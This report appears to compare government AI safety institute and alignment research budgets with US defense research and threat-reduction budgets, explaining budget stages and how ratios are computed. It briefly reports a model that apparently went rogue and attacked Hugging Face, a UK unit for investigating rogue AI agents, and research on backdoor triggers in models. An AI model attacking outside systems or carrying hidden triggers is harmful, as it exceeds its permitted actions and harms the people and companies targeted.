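# Government AI safety budgets compared with defense research and threat-reduction budgets

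## What is being compared, and how to read a budget figure

Since 2023, several governments have set up offices that test advanced artificial intelligence systems and study how they could cause harm, and some have begun to pay for research on making them dependable. The sums are small next to what governments spend on military research, or on keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the wrong hands. The US office, CAISI, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk research, reports an enacted budget of $4.322 billion for the same year.

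Defense is a reasonable comparison because much of its spending also pays for protection against events that may never happen. But the contrast depends heavily on which organizations are compared and which of several legitimate budget figures is used for each.

### The bodies, and one field of research

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and researches their risks. Official names are a poor guide because they keep changing. The US institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), opened as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST (2025) announced its conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its tasks include voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified tests for dangerous capabilities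 in hacking, biology and chemical weapons, and checks of foreign systems for back doors (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a directorate of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It studies what advanced systems can do and, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, develops and tests ways to reduce the risks. Neither institute can compel a company to do anything (Transformer, *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*), so their budgets mostly pay for expertise.

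Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Testing might examine whether a model could break into a computer network if told to, while alignment research looks for ways to build a model that won't do so on its own. In July 2026, according to FedScoop, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. An institute can do both testing and alignment research. But alignment research has no agency of its own and therefore no budget line. Anyone who wants a public total has to piece it together from grants.

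The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research for the US military. The government created it in response to the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957, and its stated mission is to create and prevent technological surprise. Each program manager defines a program and pays teams from universities, companies and government to establish a proof of concept, which other organizations then turn into equipment. Among defense programs, DARPA's method is the most similar to public AI research funding, but its purpose is less similar because much of the money goes to making US forces stronger rather than making any technology safer.

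The Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) is the Defense Department's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction. (The executive branch now calls the department the Department of War, but bills in Congress still use the older name.) According to its *FY 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2025), DTRA was created on 1 October 1998, when a reform merged a special weapons agency and an on-site inspection agency with parts of the threat-reduction and chemical-biological defense programs. Its staff verify arms control treaties, develop detection equipment and help commanders plan for enemies with such weapons. They also support the safety and readiness of the US nuclear arsenal, which has no counterpart in the work of an AI safety institute. DTRA's total budget therefore overstates what the United States spends through it on reducing threats.

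The Cooperative Threat Reduction program (CTR), begun in 1991, pays to secure or destroy weapons and dangerous materials abroad. DTRA runs it with partner governments and describes a layered approach of eliminating, securing, detecting and interdicting. Of the defense programs in the comparison, it is probably the most similar to AI safety funding, because it aims to prevent a danger from materializing. CTR is part of DTRA but has its own account in the federal budget, so a DTRA total may or may not already include it, and adding the two could count CTR twice.

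Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation (DNN) is the account that funds work against the spread and theft of nuclear material by the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department. Despite its name, DNN is not part of the Pentagon's budget, but it does count toward the wider "national defense" total. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *FY 2027 Defense Budget Request Briefing Book Fact Sheet* (2026) puts the Energy Department's share of that total at $34 billion in fiscal 2026. DNN is one of several accounts in that share.

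### A US figure from request to payment

A US federal fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, according to the Congressional Budget Office's guide to budget terms. Fiscal 2027 therefore began on 1 October 2026. CAISI's funding for that year illustrates the early stages of the budget process.

A **request** is the president's proposal to Congress, which Congress is not bound to follow. According to NSF's *Federal Budgeting and Appropriations Process*, the White House budget office starts giving agencies guidance in July of the calendar year before the fiscal year begins, and the president sends Congress the request on or around the first Monday in February. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, June 2026) shows that the fiscal 2027 request would raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million. FedScoop gives $10 million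 for fiscal 2026, so the starting figure may be imprecise.

**Authorization.** An authorization law sets up or continues a program and may state how much Congress can later provide for it. A House bill to write CAISSI into law, H.R. 9363, would authorize $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment raising that to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know what the institute would need. In the summer of 2026, three figures were circulating for the same small office, and none of them was money the office could spend. The yearly defense authorization bill can also differ from the department's request. For fiscal 2027, the House proposed $1.7 billion more for selected weapons than the department had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

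Congress provides funds only through an **appropriation**. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) is a bill "to authorize appropriations", while in the House Appropriations Committee's defense spending bill (2026) the sums "are appropriated, out of any money in the Treasury". Appropriations can be higher or lower than the president's request. The fiscal 2026 defense act was $8.4 billion above it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee. Gates and Szakal showed a House draft with $725.4 million for the laboratory programs of NIST, CAISSI's parent agency, against a request of $729.2 million, while both chambers were still at work. If Congress has not passed appropriations when the fiscal year starts on 1 October, it can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap that typically holds agencies at the previous year's amounts.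 Under one of those, CAISSI would stay near $10 million whatever the president had requested.

When Congress appropriates money, the agency gains "budget authority", meaning permission to make commitments, but the Treasury sets no money aside (Saturno 2022, *Introduction to Budget Authority*). The agency incurs a legally binding **obligation** when it hires someone or signs a contract.

**Outlay.** The Treasury then pays, sometimes years afterwards.

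The last stages, obligation and payment, are visible only for years that have closed. In fiscal 2025, the account that pays the Marine Corps Reserve had $979 million in budget authority. It took on $946 million of new obligations and paid out $941 million, according to the White House (2026), and $45 million of those payments came from earlier years' balances. The three totals are close because payroll money is spent quickly. CTR money can be spent more slowly. OpenOMB's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Account* shows an appropriation of $350,999,000 for fiscal 2024 under a law that the president signed on 23 March 2024, nearly six months into the year. DTRA could obligate the money until the end of fiscal 2026, so payments can come well after fiscal 2024.

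Published tables tend to put these types of figure side by side. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026) lists "actuals" of $861.9 billion for fiscal 2025, $1,009.1 billion "enacted" for 2026, and a "request" of $1,450 billion for 2027. The 2027 figure also assumes that Congress will pass a separate law worth $350 billion. A growth rate calculated from 2025 to 2027 therefore compares an actual amount with one the administration hopes to get.

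### A UK figure from Spending Review to accounts

The UK financial year runs from 1 April to 31 March, and the Treasury sets most departmental budgets several years ahead in a Spending Review. The June 2025 review gave AISI £240 million over four years, as Civil Service World reported. On 30 October 2025, DSIT (2025) split this into £60 million for each year from 2026–27 to 2029–30 and listed £66 million for 2025–26. The yearly budget is therefore planned to fall by 9% between 2025–26 and 2026–27, before inflation. DSIT describes the money as enough "to maintain current operations" and warns that its figures are a guide and may not match the year-end accounts.

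Departments ask Parliament to approve their spending each year in documents called Estimates. MPs vote on totals for the whole department, not on a sum for AISI. For 2026–27, DSIT (2026) sought £917.8 million for day-to-day spending and £15.2 billion for capital. The department classes research and development as capital, and AISI appears in its research plans, so the institute's funding is probably in the capital total. A Supplementary Estimate can change the totals later in the year.

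The Budget, the chancellor's yearly statement on tax and spending, can add to what the Spending Review settled. On 24 October 2026, four days before that year's Budget, the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That sum would triple a £60 million annual budget if spent in one year, or raise it by half if spread evenly over four. After the year ends, the department's accounts give the outturn, the UK term for what it actually spent. DSIT (2026) laid its accounts for 2025–26 before Parliament in July 2026.

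### One program, four sizes

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose the US government announces a new AI testing office with $200 million over five years. The president requests $50 million for the first year, and Congress appropriates $40 million. Hiring is slow and most contracts run into the next year, so the office has paid out only $16 million by 30 September. Each of these figures can be compared with a hypothetical defense program's $4 billion appropriation for the same year.

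| Figure for the testing office | Amount | $4 billion divided by that amount |
|---|---|---|
| Announced total, five years | $200 million | 20 |
| Request, first year | $50 million | 80 |
| Appropriation, first year | $40 million | 100 |
| Outlays, first year | $16 million | 250 |

Every number in the table is accurate, but the largest ratio is more than twelve times the smallest. A spending ratio is a defense budget divided by an AI safety budget for the same year and the same type of figure. Only the ratio of 100 divides an appropriation by an appropriation for the same year. A ratio of 100 is two orders of magnitude, where each order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Dividing outlays by outlays would also be fair, but it tends to make a new program look small in its first year, because established programs are still paying for old contracts and new ones are not. If the defense program paid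 out $3.6 billion, the outlay ratio would be 225.

The comparison also depends on what counts as AI safety. A narrow count includes only dedicated institutes and grants, while a broad count adds AI security, biosecurity and defense-funded work on AI reliability. The National AI Biosecurity Initiative, to which HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) assigns £165 million, belongs only in the broad count. The $2.2 billion that the Department of War requests for research on AI techniques belongs in neither, except for any part that pays for reliability work, which belongs in the broad count. Any DARPA funding for AI reliability would appear in both the broad AI safety total and DARPA's budget, so a careful ratio has to remove it from one of them.

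### Two questions and an order of work

Budget documents show the size of the spending gap, within the limits above. Adjusting that gap for the threats also requires estimates of how likely each harm is and how bad it would be, which budget documents don't provide. The risk-adjusted ratio is the spending ratio corrected for those estimates.

The two answers can differ a great deal. Suppose a government spends 100 times as much on one danger as on another. If the first danger carries 100 times the expected harm, the spending is proportionate and the adjusted gap disappears. If the two carry equal expected harm, the whole gap remains, and if the less-funded danger is the worse one, the gap grows. Two people who disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is can therefore agree on every budget figure and still disagree about whether the spending is out of proportion. The first answer should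 be a number with a modest margin of error, and the second a range, possibly a wide one.

This report first totals the AI safety institutes' budgets, public funding for alignment and AI safety research, and the defense budget lines. It converts these figures to the same currency, year and type of budget to calculate spending ratios, then adjusts the ratios using estimates of harm. Because AI safety programs are only a few years old, it also compares them with Cooperative Threat Reduction (CTR) and the other defense programs at the same age. It then examines what the money buys, whether a gap of this size amounts to underspending, and how much of the gap the currently proposed increases would close.

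## Counting the budgets of national AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States publish enough to track their institutes' money from year to year. Most other governments gave a single figure when their institute opened, or none. The British and American figures still need some work before they can go into a table, because both institutes have money listed under more than one heading and the newest British sum has no dates.

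### Britain: £100 million, then £60 million a year

In April 2023 the UK government announced an initial £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, and ministers promised to maintain its 2024–25 funding level every year until the end of the decade, as long as it could show that it still needed the money. The £100 million therefore probably covered two financial years, 2023–24 and 2024–25. An even split gives £50 million a year, but the taskforce started hiring in mid-2023, so it probably spent less than that in its first year.

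DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, a memorandum to Parliament on changes to the department's budget, compares each research body's plan for 2025–26 with its spending in 2024–25. The 2024–25 figure for AISI is blank because, according to the memorandum, the institute "was established at the start of 2025-26". But by then it had been running for well over a year. A separate budget line seems to have started in April 2025, and the earlier spending presumably sits under some other DSIT heading. The institute was testing models in 2024–25, so the right entry for that year is "unknown, probably some tens of millions" rather than zero.

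The new budget line began only weeks after Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the "Safety" in the institute's name would become "Security". According to Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute*, the name was meant to reflect a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Some of that work, such as the fraud research, is further from AI safety as most researchers use the term. DSIT budgets for the institute as a whole, so there is no good way to separate out this work, and the narrow count has to include the entire line.

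For 2025–26, DSIT (2025) planned £66 million, and the later memorandum raised the plan to £69.0 million. The memorandum gives its research figures as background and warns that they aren't firm spending commitments, so actual spending may differ from both figures. The drop to £60 million in 2026–27 is 13% from the higher figure and 9% from the lower one.

A 13% cut seems inconsistent with DSIT's footnote about maintaining current operations, unless 2025–26 included one-off purchases or the institute expected money from elsewhere. DSIT doesn't explain the discrepancy. The amount is also flat in cash terms, so if prices rose 2% a year, £60 million in 2029–30 would buy what about £56.5 million buys in 2026–27.

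In the same table, funding for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which the government set up to support high-risk research, rises from £184 million to £400 million over the period. According to its footnote, DSIT will also look for chances to give the agency more. So in October 2025 the department was planning no growth for the AI institute.

The Budget of October 2026 changed that plan by adding £120 million. HM Treasury gives no period for the sum, although the same announcement spreads £23 million for an AI Economics Institute over three years and lists £10 million per year for work on the effects of AI on jobs. *Budget Bytes* (2026), a post-Budget summary by the technology trade body techUK, also lists "another £120m" for AISI without dates. techUK treats the AI security money as new, but says that the Budget repackaged existing money for quantum technology.

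Without a period, the yearly budget can only be a range. The institute is very unlikely to get the whole sum in 2026–27, because only about five months of the financial year remained when the chancellor spoke. Three other cases are more realistic:

- An even spread over the four years from 2026–27 to 2029–30 gives £90 million a year.
- An even spread over the three years that start in April 2027 gives £100 million a year. This seems the most plausible reading, since those are the full years left in the Spending Review period and the Economics Institute's money also runs for three years.
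- Two years of heavy spending would give £120 million in each, followed by a fall back to £60 million.

All three add up to £360 million over the four years, an average of £90 million a year. That average holds however the Treasury times the payments, if all the money arrives by March 2030. It is the safest single figure for the whole period, while £60 million remains the safest for 2026–27 alone.

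| Financial year | AISI's money | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 and 2024–25 | £100 million, probably for both years together | Announcement; yearly split unknown |
| 2025–26 | £66 million, later £69 million | Plan, then revised plan |
| 2026–27 | £60 million, plus any early share of the £120 million | Plan |
| 2027–28 to 2029–30 | £60 million a year, or about £100 million if the £120 million covers these three years | Plan, plus an assumption about timing |

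AISI had more than 100 technical staff when DSIT published its 2025–26 annual report. Dividing AISI's £69 million budget by 100 gives £690,000 each, far more than a civil service salary, so much of the budget must pay for other things, such as computing, support staff and grants to outside researchers. Anyone who adds those grants to AISI's budget to get a wider total will count them twice.

The 2026 Budget also created a National Agentic Security Unit alongside AISI, with £40 million in funding, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). The unit will investigate and respond to incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) go rogue. It sounds more like an accident investigator than a testing laboratory, so it belongs in the broad count for now. If it starts testing systems before their release, it should move to the narrow count.

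### The United States: a ceiling inside a floor

The American institute's funding has stayed about the same since Congress first provided for it. The fiscal 2024 spending law allowed up to $10 million. Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution for fiscal 2025, so that amount should have carried over. Most of the confusion concerns fiscal 2026.

According to the explanatory statement that accompanied the law, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, NIST was to receive "no less than $55,000,000" for its AI research and measurement. Of that, "up to $10,000,000" was to expand NIST's AI efforts through the institute.

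Under the statement, NIST must spend at least $55 million on AI overall but can give the institute no more than $10 million, and giving it $7 million would also comply. Counting the whole $55 million as the institute's budget therefore overstates that budget by a factor of at least five and a half.

People who repeat the $10 million figure tend to omit that it is a ceiling. In April 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other signatories wrote to House appropriators asking for more money for NIST, and their letter describes the $10 million as "allocated" to the institute (ARI 2026). The error matters little for a rough comparison, but if the institute received less than the maximum, every ratio that divides a defense or threat-reduction budget by $10 million will be slightly too low.

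NIST's own figure is slightly higher. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists an existing base of $11 million for the institute. Inflation can't account for the extra million, because NIST adjusted its whole AI line upward by only 1.7%. NIST may have added money from the rest of its AI budget, or it may count some shared costs as the institute's. The submission requests a $16 million increase, for a total of $27 million, whereas Gates and Szakal gave $28 million for the same request. NIST's total is the better one to use, because it comes from the agency itself and equals the base plus the increase.

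| Fiscal year | The institute | All AI work at NIST |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million | Unknown |
| 2025 | About $10 million, inferred from the continuing resolution | $51.0 million |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million in the explanatory statement; $11 million in NIST's base | $56.0 million |
| 2027 (request) | $27 million | $73.0 million |

The right-hand column shows NIST's whole AI line, which funds the institute as well as guidelines, benchmarks and standards for measuring how well AI systems perform. The president's 2027 request would cut NIST's total budget by 54% from fiscal 2026, but raise the AI line by 30% and the institute's budget by 145%. Nearly all of the increase in the AI line would go to the institute, while the rest of the line would stay at about $45 million. Using the AI line as a measure of the institute's budget would therefore overstate its size and understate its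 proposed growth.

The amount appropriated for a year can also differ from the amount committed. NIST had $51.0 million for AI in fiscal 2025 but committed only $38.2 million of it that year. It then expected to commit $70.0 million in fiscal 2026, more than that year's appropriation, because unspent money had carried over. NIST doesn't break out the institute's share of these commitments, so it isn't possible to tell whether the institute itself was slow to spend.

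The institute's own headcount is also unknown, as NIST lists only a total of 93 posts for all of its AI work in fiscal 2026. The 2027 request would add 34 posts, all connected with the institute's expansion, including five scientists to run AI evaluations and two senior specialists in offensive hacking. Of the $16 million increase in the first year, $3.7 million is for the new staff's salaries, assuming the posts are vacant a quarter of the time, and $1.4 million is for benefits. Research contracts, equipment, outside services and utilities take up most of the rest.

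The institute had trouble filling the posts it already had. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (8 November 2026) describes a "tiny" division that has lost staff, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now also the acting director. Two anonymous former officials told Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked the institute's officials to report to it informally. Critics worry that this could let politics affect the findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the institute more money.

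The institute could easily spend less than the $10 million maximum because staff have left and its leadership is unsettled. Actual payments for fiscal 2026 would show whether it does, but the institute has no separate figure for them.

The Associated Press report also says that the institute's $10 million is about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget. This comparison seems to use the flat £60 million plan and leave out the October addition. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts the new £120 million to $161 million, or $1.34 to the pound, and at that rate £60 million is about $80 million, eight times the American figure. If AISI's budget rises to £100 million, or $134 million, the American institute will have about one-thirteenth as much, unless Congress raises its funding too.

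### Other institutes, and budgets that nobody has published

Outside Britain and the United States, most available figures date from when each institute opened, and some are now at least two years old. They are the amounts governments promised, which later budgets may have changed. In the table, "unknown" means that no separate figure is available, not that the institute has no money.

| Body | Start | Money and period | Staff | What the figure covers |
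|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 2024 | Unknown for safety work alone | More than 140 planned | Staff figure covers the whole office, including regulation |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Unknown | The institute |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Part of an existing public technology agency |
| South Korea AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Unknown | About 30 planned | Part of a state research institute |
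| Singapore AI Safety Institute | 2024 | S$50 million, announced in 2022 | Unknown | The university center that took on the role |
| India AI Safety Institute | Announced January 2025 | 204.6 million rupees over five years | Unknown | All "safe and trusted AI" work in the national AI program |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | A$29.9 million, period unclear | Unknown | The institute |
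| France, INESIA | January 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | A network of existing state bodies |

Canada's budget is the most usable of these because it has a total, a period and a dedicated institute. It works out at C$10 million a year if the government spreads the money evenly. The Canadian institute's initials, CAISI, are the same as the American institute's were until its latest change of name, so a search for "CAISI budget" will turn up both. The two annual figures look alike apart from the currency.

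India has the most extreme case of a budget line that covers much more than the institute. The national AI program that includes the institute has a budget of about 103.7 billion rupees over five years, mostly for things like computing capacity, startups and skills. Its heading for safe and trusted AI has 204.6 million rupees, roughly one five-hundredth of the total, and the institute gets only part of that because the heading also funds research projects. Counting the whole program as the institute's budget is the same mistake that turns $10 million into $55 million in the American case, but with a far bigger effect.

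The EU AI Office is hard to classify. It enforces the European Union's rules on companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which neither AISI nor the American institute can do. Only one of the five units that the European Commission announced for it in 2024 had "AI safety" in its name, and others had jobs such as encouraging innovation. Counting all 140 planned staff as AI safety staff would make the EU appear to have a larger institute than Britain, but leaving the office out would ignore its safety unit, which does much the same work as a national institute. Its safety budget is best listed as "unknown", with a note that the true figure is above zero.

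France and Singapore built their institutes from existing organizations. France brought together several state bodies, including its cybersecurity agency and a national research institute for computing, without creating a new legal entity. The staff are still on those bodies' payrolls, and in such cases a small or missing institute budget may be a poor measure of how much work is done. Singapore's figure probably overstates what its institute spends on AI safety, because the S$50 million was for research into digital trust in general and dates from two years before the university center became the country's AI safety institute.

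The two budgets with a clear yearly figure, AISI's £60 million and the American institute's $10 million, give a floor of about $90 million for 2026–27, almost nine-tenths of it British. If the October money brings AISI to £100 million a year, the floor rises to roughly $144 million. Canada would add several million dollars to either figure. The unknown budgets would add more, though an institute with 30 staff is unlikely to cost nearly as much as AISI. The narrow count therefore depends more on decisions in one British department than on most of the gaps in the table.

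### Computing time and company credits

Institutes also receive resources that don't appear in their budgets. Testing an advanced model requires access to the model and a lot of computing power, which governments and AI companies sometimes provide for free.

When the UK government founded AISI, it promised the institute priority access to national computing facilities. One of these, the Isambard-AI supercomputer at the University of Bristol, opened in July 2025. The cost of such a machine is public spending under another heading, and a careful count adds only the part that the institute uses. If a government pays £200 million for a machine that lasts five years, and an institute uses 5% of its time, the institute receives £2 million of computing a year, before electricity and maintenance. Adding the full £200 million would greatly overstate the institute's budget. If nobody knows the institute's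 share, it is better to leave the computing out and note that the total is somewhat too low.

Company credits are harder to count, and the sums can be much larger. The AI Biosecurity Lab, which the 2026 Budget created with £100 million of public money, will also get up to £200 million in AI model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. At face value, the full £200 million is twice the lab's cash budget and more than three times what AISI had planned to spend in a year.

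There are good reasons not to add the donated credits to the cash. Their stated value is again an "up to" figure, so the lab may use much less. The companies also set the price of their own product, and running a model for one more customer probably costs them less than they charge. Credits can't pay a biologist or buy laboratory equipment. Defense budgets record what legislatures provide, so a total that included donated credits would not be the same type of figure.

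A more reasonable value is what the recipient would have paid for the service with its own money. Suppose the lab uses £80 million of credits at list price, but would have bought only £20 million of model use if it had to pay. The gift then saves it £20 million. The remaining £60 million of credits let the lab run extra experiments, but are worth less to it than their list price. This calculation requires usage records that are rarely public. Until they are, the £200 million belongs in a separate note beside the cash total.

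Early access to unreleased models is also a gift in kind, and it has no price. AISI has access agreements with the major developers, and the American institute relies on voluntary ones. This access may be worth more to the institutes than any credits, because without it they could only test systems that the public already uses. But a company can withdraw access it gives voluntarily. The Associated Press notes that AI companies can also limit the access of the independent firms they hire to check their safety practices. Governments can cut an institute's appropriation too, but the companies being tested don't make that decision.

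## Counting public money for alignment and AI safety research

Governments also pay universities, nonprofits and companies to research AI safety. Most of the traceable money since 2023 is British. Some of it is already included in the institutes' budgets, and companies and philanthropists supply part of the largest alignment fund.

### The programs since 2023

Each annual rate in the table is the total divided by the length of the grants.

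| Program | Total | Length | Awards | Annual rate | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK-led, 2025) | £27 million, partly private | Up to 24 months | 60 | £13.5 million for two years | Alignment |
| Systemic Safety Grants (UK, 2024) | £8.5 million, of which £4 million in the first phase | 12 months | 20 | £4 million for one year | Protecting services and infrastructure that use AI |
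| Challenge Fund (UK, 2025) | £5 million | Unknown | Unknown | Up to £5 million | Misuse, safeguards, human oversight |
| Safeguarded AI (UK, 2024) | £59 million | Four years assumed | Unknown | About £15 million | Mathematical guarantees for AI systems |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US, 2023) | $20 million, partly private | Four years assumed | Unknown | About $5 million | Safety of systems that learn from data |
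| Canadian AI Safety Institute's research program (2024) | About C$27 million | Five years assumed | Unknown | About C$5 million | AI safety in general |
| EU AI Office tender (2025) | About €9 million | Three years assumed | Unknown | About €3 million | Testing models for severe risks |

The Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and new partners helped add £12 million in February 2026, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so the average award is about £450,000 if the whole £27 million goes out as grants. Among the grantees, LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in plain language so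 that people can follow the reasoning. A group that includes the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris is studying rules and incentives that could keep AI agents under control. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict.

The £27 million isn't a yearly budget. When the first grants went out, the UK government promised a second round that summer (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*). AISI now thinks a similar program is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to run other academic grants (AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project*). It's unclear how much of the money AISI has committed. The project's website lists over £27 million in awards, while a minister told Parliament in March that the fund was distributing "up to" that amount (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial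 Intelligence*, 2026). The table spreads the sum over two years because that is the longest recommended grant length. If most projects finish within a year, spending will be closer to £27 million in the first year and almost nothing in the second.

The two older AISI schemes are smaller and less focused on alignment. The Systemic Safety Grants fund research on protecting systems such as hospitals and financial markets from AI failures. The first phase was worth £4 million, with another £4.5 million to follow in later phases, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. AISI then awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000 (AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*), which would total £4 million only if every project received the maximum. Until AISI announces more awards, £4 million is a safer figure than the full £8.5 million. The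 first grants ran for 12 months, according to C2D3's *AI Safety Institute*, and AISI had awarded them by mid-2025, so little of that money is likely to be spent in 2026–27.

The £5 million Challenge Fund covers subjects such as AI misuse and human oversight (Turner, in *UK Gov Launches £5M Challenge Fund to Strengthen AI Security*). AISI set the grants at between £50,000 and £200,000 each (AI Security Institute's *Grants*), so the money would fund between 25 and 100 projects. The timing is less clear. DSIT (2025) opened applications in March 2025 and expected to name the winners within 12 weeks. A later notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's contracts website, took applications until August and lists 1 April 2026 as both the start and end date, which can't be right for a research project. The table treats the whole £5 million as one year's money, so its annual rate is probably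 too high.

Safeguarded AI, the largest program in the table, belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the program's backing at £59 million. The original idea was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that checks another system's actions against a mathematical model of the world and a written specification of what is safe. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single nonprofit to develop the machine learning for it. It has since moved that £18 million, almost a third of the program's funding, into software tools for writing specifications and checking proofs. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* attributes the change to AI having advanced faster than ARIA expected.

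In May 2026 ARIA also narrowed the program's applications to cybersecurity. The program still aims to provide guarantees about how software behaves, so the narrow count here includes the whole £59 million, but the case for including it is weaker than in 2024. ARIA programs usually last three to five years. Spread over an assumed four years, the funding is about £15 million a year, compared with about £20 million over three years or £12 million over five.

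The American program is much smaller. In 2023 the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research, started Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with $20 million from its own budget and two philanthropies, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Researchers had to show that a system would stay safe in conditions its designers hadn't foreseen. The research is closer to safety engineering than to alignment, although the two overlap. The foundation announced the first $10.9 million of grants that October.

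CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, runs the Canadian institute's research program, which is part of the institute's C$50 million budget. The European AI Office is spending its €9 million on contracts, rather than grants, for technical help with testing models for dangers such as chemical weapons and loss of human control. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research program, also funds work on trustworthy AI but has no separate budget line for safety.

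Britain has the same problem on a larger scale. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, plans to spend £1,584 million on AI over the four years from 2026–27 (UKRI). "Responsible and trustworthy AI" is one of six priorities in its AI strategy, but UKRI gives no figure for it. The other priorities include skills, data and economic growth, so the amount for safety is far below the full £1,584 million, though surely above zero.

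### Taking out duplicates and private money

The AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project with money from DSIT, according to *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (AISI, 2025), so any grant money AISI put into the project is already in its budget. The same is true of the Challenge Fund and of AISI's part of the Systemic Safety Grants, which it ran with parts of UKRI. Adding all three headline totals to AISI's budget could overstate the public money by tens of millions of pounds.

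The simplest rule is to count public money where the legislature or the department first provides it. Suppose AISI pays £200,000 of a £500,000 grant, ARIA pays £100,000, OpenAI pays £150,000 and a cloud company provides £50,000 of computing credits. A total that already includes AISI's budget should rise by only ARIA's £100,000. If the total also includes an ARIA program, that £100,000 may already be counted there. AISI allows recipients to have other funders but requires them to declare it, so a university's announcement may include money that appears in another agency's total.

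Taking out the private money is harder, because AISI names the backers without saying what each of them gave. OpenAI is the exception, with £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. At launch the project also offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, according to DIGIT. If those credits are part of the £27 million, the calculation is:

- £27 million in total
- less £5.6 million from OpenAI, leaving £21.4 million
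- less up to £5 million in credits, leaving £16.4 million

The public share is probably well below £16.4 million and may be nearer £10 million. Microsoft, Anthropic and several charities and investment funds are also backers, and for-profit applicants may receive venture capital instead of grants. Only one of the six partners that joined in February 2026, the Australian institute, is a government body, so most of the extra £12 million is likely to be private. Even the maximum of £16.4 million comes to £8.2 million a year over two years, compared with the £13.5 million in the table.

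How much of that public share AISI paid is also unknown. The other public backers are UKRI, ARIA, and the Canadian and Australian institutes. In the grant rules, AISI recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, while other funders' projects could run for up to two years. AISI originally planned to choose the winners in November 2025, so its own projects would have finished around the end of that financial year. AISI seems to have wanted to pay for them mostly from a single year's budget.

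Public money beyond the British and American institutes' budgets is therefore about £15 million a year from ARIA, just under £4 million from the US program, just under £3 million from the EU tender, and between zero and £8 million from the Alignment Project. The total is £22 million to £30 million, at the earlier rate of $1.34 to the pound. It excludes the Canadian program, which belongs with Canada's institute. The US figure is slightly too high because philanthropists paid for part of the program.

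### Programs that belong on both sides

Some defense agencies, including DARPA, pay for research that would count as AI safety if a civilian institute did it. DARPA's AI Quantified program, announced in 2024, seeks mathematical ways to guarantee what an AI system can do and when it will fail, similar to Safeguarded AI. Its SABER program, which followed in 2025, resembles AISI's security testing, but it is setting up a team to attack military AI systems and find their weaknesses before an enemy does.

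The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) is the US intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA. Its TrojAI program, which began in 2019, worked on detecting hidden triggers in AI models. A model with a hidden trigger behaves normally until its input contains a particular word or image, and then gives the answer an attacker wants. NIST, the American institute's parent agency, ran the tests for TrojAI, so some of the program's spending may pass through the same agency as the institute's.

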